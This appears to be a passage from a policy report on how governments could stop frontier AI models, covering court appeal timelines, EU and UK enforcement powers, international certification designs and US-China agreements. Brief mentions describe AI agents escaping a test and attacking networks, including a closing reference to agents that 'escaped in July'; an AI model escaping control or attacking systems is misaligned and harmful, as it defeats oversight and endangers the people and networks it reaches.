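In the EU, the Commission must hear a company and give reasons before deciding against it. Judges then check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, but they do not overturn complex technical judgements unless the Commission made a clear mistake. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision. The company can ask for a suspension, but it must show serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue is usually not enough.

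A full case can last far longer than any model stays in use. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the dispute ended only in 2024, when the Court of Justice upheld a ruling in Intel's favour. The EU's General Court can speed up urgent cases, as it did when ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, challenged the EU's stricter rules for the largest digital platforms. The table compares the ByteDance case with Anthropic's two lawsuits and with the legal deadlines for appealing emergency orders in American aviation.

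| Case | First ruling on whether to suspend the decision | Main ruling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic in California | 17 days | 171 days |
| Anthropic in Washington | 30 days | 200 days |
| ByteDance in the EU | 85 days | 244 days |
| Emergency aviation order | 5 days | 60 days |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) acted quickly, temporarily blocking the government's actions in March after finding that Anthropic had received no notice or opportunity to respond. The Washington case took 200 days even though the judges agreed to hurry, and it isn't over. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour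 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If a developer wins its appeal after 200 days, few customers may still want its model. At the $10 million a day assumed in the earlier licensing example, wrongly blocking a safe model for 200 days costs $2 billion. If a judge corrects the mistake in five days, it costs $50 million. Fast appeals need not weaken protection, because the order blocking the model can stay in force until the judge decides, as it does in aviation.

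Aviation regulation has the best deadlines, but copying its separate appeals board has become riskier since the Slaughter ruling. According to DLA Piper, the power to decide cases is among those that can expose an agency's leaders to dismissal, so a president might be able to fire board members who ruled against him. It would be safer to have appeals heard by a small group of federal judges with life tenure. They would need their own technical advisers and access to classified evidence, much like the court that reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance.

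Even independent judges may defer to the government when it invokes national security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while Anthropic's case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An AI law could make such deference less automatic by requiring the regulator to show the judge the test results behind its order and explain why a narrower restriction would not work.

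## Regulating models across borders

Even a stop order that survives in court binds only the people and companies a government can reach. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so regulators in other countries will deal mainly with foreign companies.

### What a national regulator can reach

A regulator can usually put pressure on a foreign developer that wants customers in its country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company switched off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still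 reach the website.

Fines are also hard to enforce against companies abroad. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €90 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law covered it. The Dutch authority was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

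A regulator can also put pressure on businesses in its own jurisdiction, such as app stores, cloud companies and the banks or hospitals that use a model. This is its main option once a developer has published the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

Blocking a model in one country protects people there from harm that comes from using it, such as dangerous medical advice. It does much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker abroad can use the same model against that country's hospitals. A regulator therefore needs influence over what happens abroad to address the dangers that worried governments most in 2026.

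Developers can also move training abroad. If a country required a licence for training, a developer could rent a data centre elsewhere. The government could apply the requirement to its own companies overseas, or control the chips they need. On 16 November the United States announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so it would do little to stop an American developer from moving a training run to Malaysia.

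### The EU as a multinational regulator

The EU shows that a regulator can cover many countries without consulting each of them on every case. A Commission order to withdraw a model applies in all 27 member states, and no national government can veto it. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

In banking and medicines, the EU has more experience of using direct power over companies or products. The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro countries since November 2014, and it can withdraw a bank's licence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the whole EU.

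| | ECB bank supervision | EMA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A board of ECB and national supervisors drafts a decision, which stands unless the ECB's Governing Council objects | The Commission, after the agency's scientific committee gives an opinion | The Commission |
| **How long it takes** | The Governing Council has up to ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency | Up to 210 days for the opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, then 67 days for the decision | No deadline |
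| **Who pays** | Banks, through annual fees of more than €650 million in total | Mostly companies, whose fees cover about nine-tenths of the budget | EU taxpayers |

The ECB is the better example for a stop order. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, customers began withdrawing their money from Sberbank Europe, a Russian-owned bank in Austria. On 27 February the ECB judged that the bank and its subsidiaries in Croatia and Slovenia were failing or likely to fail. By 1 March other authorities had arranged to sell the two subsidiaries and close the parent. The three countries did not have to negotiate a new agreement to do this.

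Setting up a supervisor that could act this quickly took a long time. Euro-area leaders decided in June 2012 to create a common bank supervisor, and the ECB started work in that role 29 months later. The law behind it needed the agreement of every EU government in 2013, but no government can now veto an ECB decision about a particular bank.

The EMA's schedule is too slow for frontier models. The assessment and decision can take 277 days. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time. But the EMA's way of finding staff is worth copying. Experts from two member states lead each assessment, and the agency pays their national authorities for the work. An AI regulator could borrow British or French testers in the same way.

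In an emergency, an EU member state can also suspend a medicine on its own territory before the EU has decided. In March 2021 Denmark, Germany, France and several other countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. On 18 March, three days after the German and French pauses, the EMA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using the vaccine. Many people still trusted it less afterwards, so reversing a wrongful stop quickly does not repair all the damage.

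### American objections to European enforcement

Unlike the ECB, which mostly supervises European banks, the AI Office mostly supervises American developers, whose government may retaliate. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks the US Trade Representative had threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral as one of them. The State Department had also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States.

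President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The accusation is hard to test because American companies make most frontier models, so nearly any rule for such models will fall mainly on those companies. Europe also has too few developers to show whether the Commission would treat them more gently.

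The complaint matters, whether or not it is justified, because the US government can impose tariffs and cut off access to models. In June, its export-control order cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5, and no European official had a say. If the Commission ordered an American developer to withdraw a model and the US government responded by restricting the next one, European businesses would lose both. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use its strongest powers even when the law clearly allows it.

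### Britain's clause on foreign AI companies

Britain may get its first legal powers over frontier developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of organisations that run essential services. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill extends regulation to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and "critical suppliers".

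Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers in September to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled a new clause for the Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

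Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains how the clause could reach companies abroad. If an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the energy company only built on published weights. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objects that the government added all this at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

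Miller makes the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. He says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by someone's "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. In November, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, and he said he might have to write to her.

The two descriptions are consistent if the government can inspect or test only after an incident. The clause would then be a far-reaching power to investigate, and neither writer describes a power to take a model off the market. Ministers also have to consult the industry and pass further regulations before the clause takes effect. Enforcement would be easiest against developers with British staff and customers. A Chinese company that releases its model's weights for free may have neither, and may not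 know that a British power company uses the model.

The government seems unsure how far to go. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has since said that Britain could lose access to American and Chinese models if it forced developers to accept independent testing. He argued in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that a country with rules and "no one to regulate" is no better off than one with companies and no rules.

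Some evidence suggests that the risk of developers withholding models from regulated markets is real but modest so far. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier models, so other laws or commercial choices must explain much of its 7%, though Smith blames regulation. The EU's figure was only four percentage points higher, even though it had a full AI law. That gap could widen now that the European Commission can fine developers.

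### Three international designs

#### Licences that other countries require

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a system called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. It would not assess individual companies or models. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

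If a regulator in a certified country refuses to license a model, the developer can't release it there. The developer can move to an uncertified country and release the model locally, but can't sell the model, or products that depend on it, in any certified market. The refusal works by denying the developer these sales, so the system becomes stronger as more large markets join.

This goes further than countries recognising each other's licences. Recognition alone spares a developer approved in one country a second review in another, but a developer that has been refused could still apply elsewhere.

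Aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA rates other countries' safety regulators, and airlines from a country that fails may not add new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not regain its rating until September 2023. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights, so the penalty pressured the government without immediately disrupting service.

Import bans are harder to apply to AI than to aircraft, because customs officers can see where an aircraft is registered but cannot easily tell whether engineers used an unlicensed model to design a car. Developers might also seek licenses in the most lenient certified country. The 737 MAX shows why other countries should keep their own power to stop a product even when they accept a foreign approval. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's review of the plane. After the plane's second crash, in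 March 2019, China grounded it first, the EU followed a day later, and the United States acted a day after that.

Demis Hassabis's plan for an American standards body relies on market access too. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it was developed. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A developer that publishes its weights for free may not mind losing the American market.

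TechCentral also quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, who argues that international standards bodies succeed only when breaking the standards carries real penalties. One of his examples is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The task force has no power over any bank, but investors respond to its lists. Kida and Paetzold found in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was added to the "grey list".

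#### An inspection agency

Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would help countries share the benefits of AI and would check that their regulators met common standards. A separate agreement would bar uncertified countries from importing the most advanced AI chips. If a developer trained a model after its regulator refused permission, and its government did nothing, the country could lose its certificate and its supply of those chips.

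Chips may give this agency more leverage than the IAEA has. Each type of nuclear equipment under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But cutting off the supply of chips works slowly, because a developer can keep using the ones it already has, and it gives countries a reason to make their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it built up its own industry, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

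The IAEA's history suggests that inspection can be far quicker than enforcement. Under its strongest agreements, inspectors can visit a site with 24 hours' notice, but they cannot shut anything down. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, first imposed sanctions in December 2006. If an AI agency took four years to respond to a forbidden training run, it would be too late to stop that model, though the response might deter another run.

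Belfield expects such an institution to take years or decades to build. He proposes starting with joint testing, then agreeing on safeguards at AI summits, and only later monitoring compliance and trying out inspections of data centres.

#### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments have already taken the first step toward regulating models across borders. In November 2024, government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed a network that runs joint tests and compares methods. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

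The network cannot refuse anything, so a bad test result binds a developer only if a member's government acts on it. If British testers found a serious flaw and told the AI Office, the Commission could open its own evaluation and order a remedy within the EU. This needs no treaty and could be done in days, if the law lets the testers share what they know. Telecompaper reports that Britain plans to limit information sharing under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would leave out Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

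Many countries would have little information to share. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information across borders and practise joint responses.

Britain hopes to build on the institutes' work when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding.

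### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments most able to control frontier AI development, have agreed on very little in writing. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

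The September meeting produced the firmest result, an announcement by both governments that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could matter a great deal if, for example, Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and attacked an American network, because each side could find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The channel does not oblige either government to stop a model.

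The November result rests on officials' later statements. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that his wording varied between "any military decisions" and "no major military operation". The second is a much weaker promise.

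China's account differed: Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This proposal also covers civilian AI, but the report does not show that Trump accepted it. The White House had not yet released its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared a few days later. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden both recorded an agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

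A shared regulator looks unlikely for now. Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of the promises reported from the summit would affect the release of a civilian model.

### Trading reach for speed

Every country that joins an international system closes a gap a developer could use, but may also add a veto. To see how much the voting rule matters, suppose 27 countries share a regulator and decide independently. On the first day of an emergency, each has a 30% chance of having read the evidence and supporting a justified stop. Each also has a 2% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a given safe model. These numbers are invented.

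| Countries needed for a temporary stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous model on the first day | Chance of wrongly stopping a safe model |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 27 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 14 | 1.4% | Almost 0% |
| Any 3 | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| Any 1 | Almost 100% | 42% |

Requiring all countries, or even a majority, to agree before blocking a model makes it almost impossible to block one quickly. Letting any single country block a model would produce far too many mistakes. Requiring agreement from a small group, such as three countries, works much better, but in practice governments often rely on the same intelligence and follow their allies, so all three could easily make the same mistake.

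Countries could have a veto when they write the treaty but not over later decisions made under it, as EU governments did with bank supervision. The treaty might let any three members, or one named official, order a model offline in every member country for 72 hours while the testing institutes review the evidence. The order would lapse unless a majority voted to extend it, and the developer could appeal to a court named in the treaty. Each member would have to write the power into its own law beforehand so that its officials had clear authority to act on an order immediately.

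An amendment proposed in Britain by the Labour MP Alex Sobel shows what that national power could look like. It would have let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. *Alex Sobel's amendment* covers only data centres and the systems they use or deploy. On its own, it could not have shut down a model running in Virginia, but a matching power in each member country would cover every data centre in the group.

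Governments will be reluctant to let foreigners switch off a product their hospitals and banks depend on. A short time limit on a shutdown makes it easier to accept, and a treaty could exempt critical users or move them to an older model. Countries that use frontier models without building them have the most to gain from a treaty. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would give African governments no say in which models reach them, whereas a treaty could give them a vote.

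Such a group could start without the United States or China, but it could then control only how its own members use a model. The developer could keep running the model at home, where the agents escaped in July, and people outside the group could still use it to attack members. To stop either, the group would need the cooperation of the developer's government.
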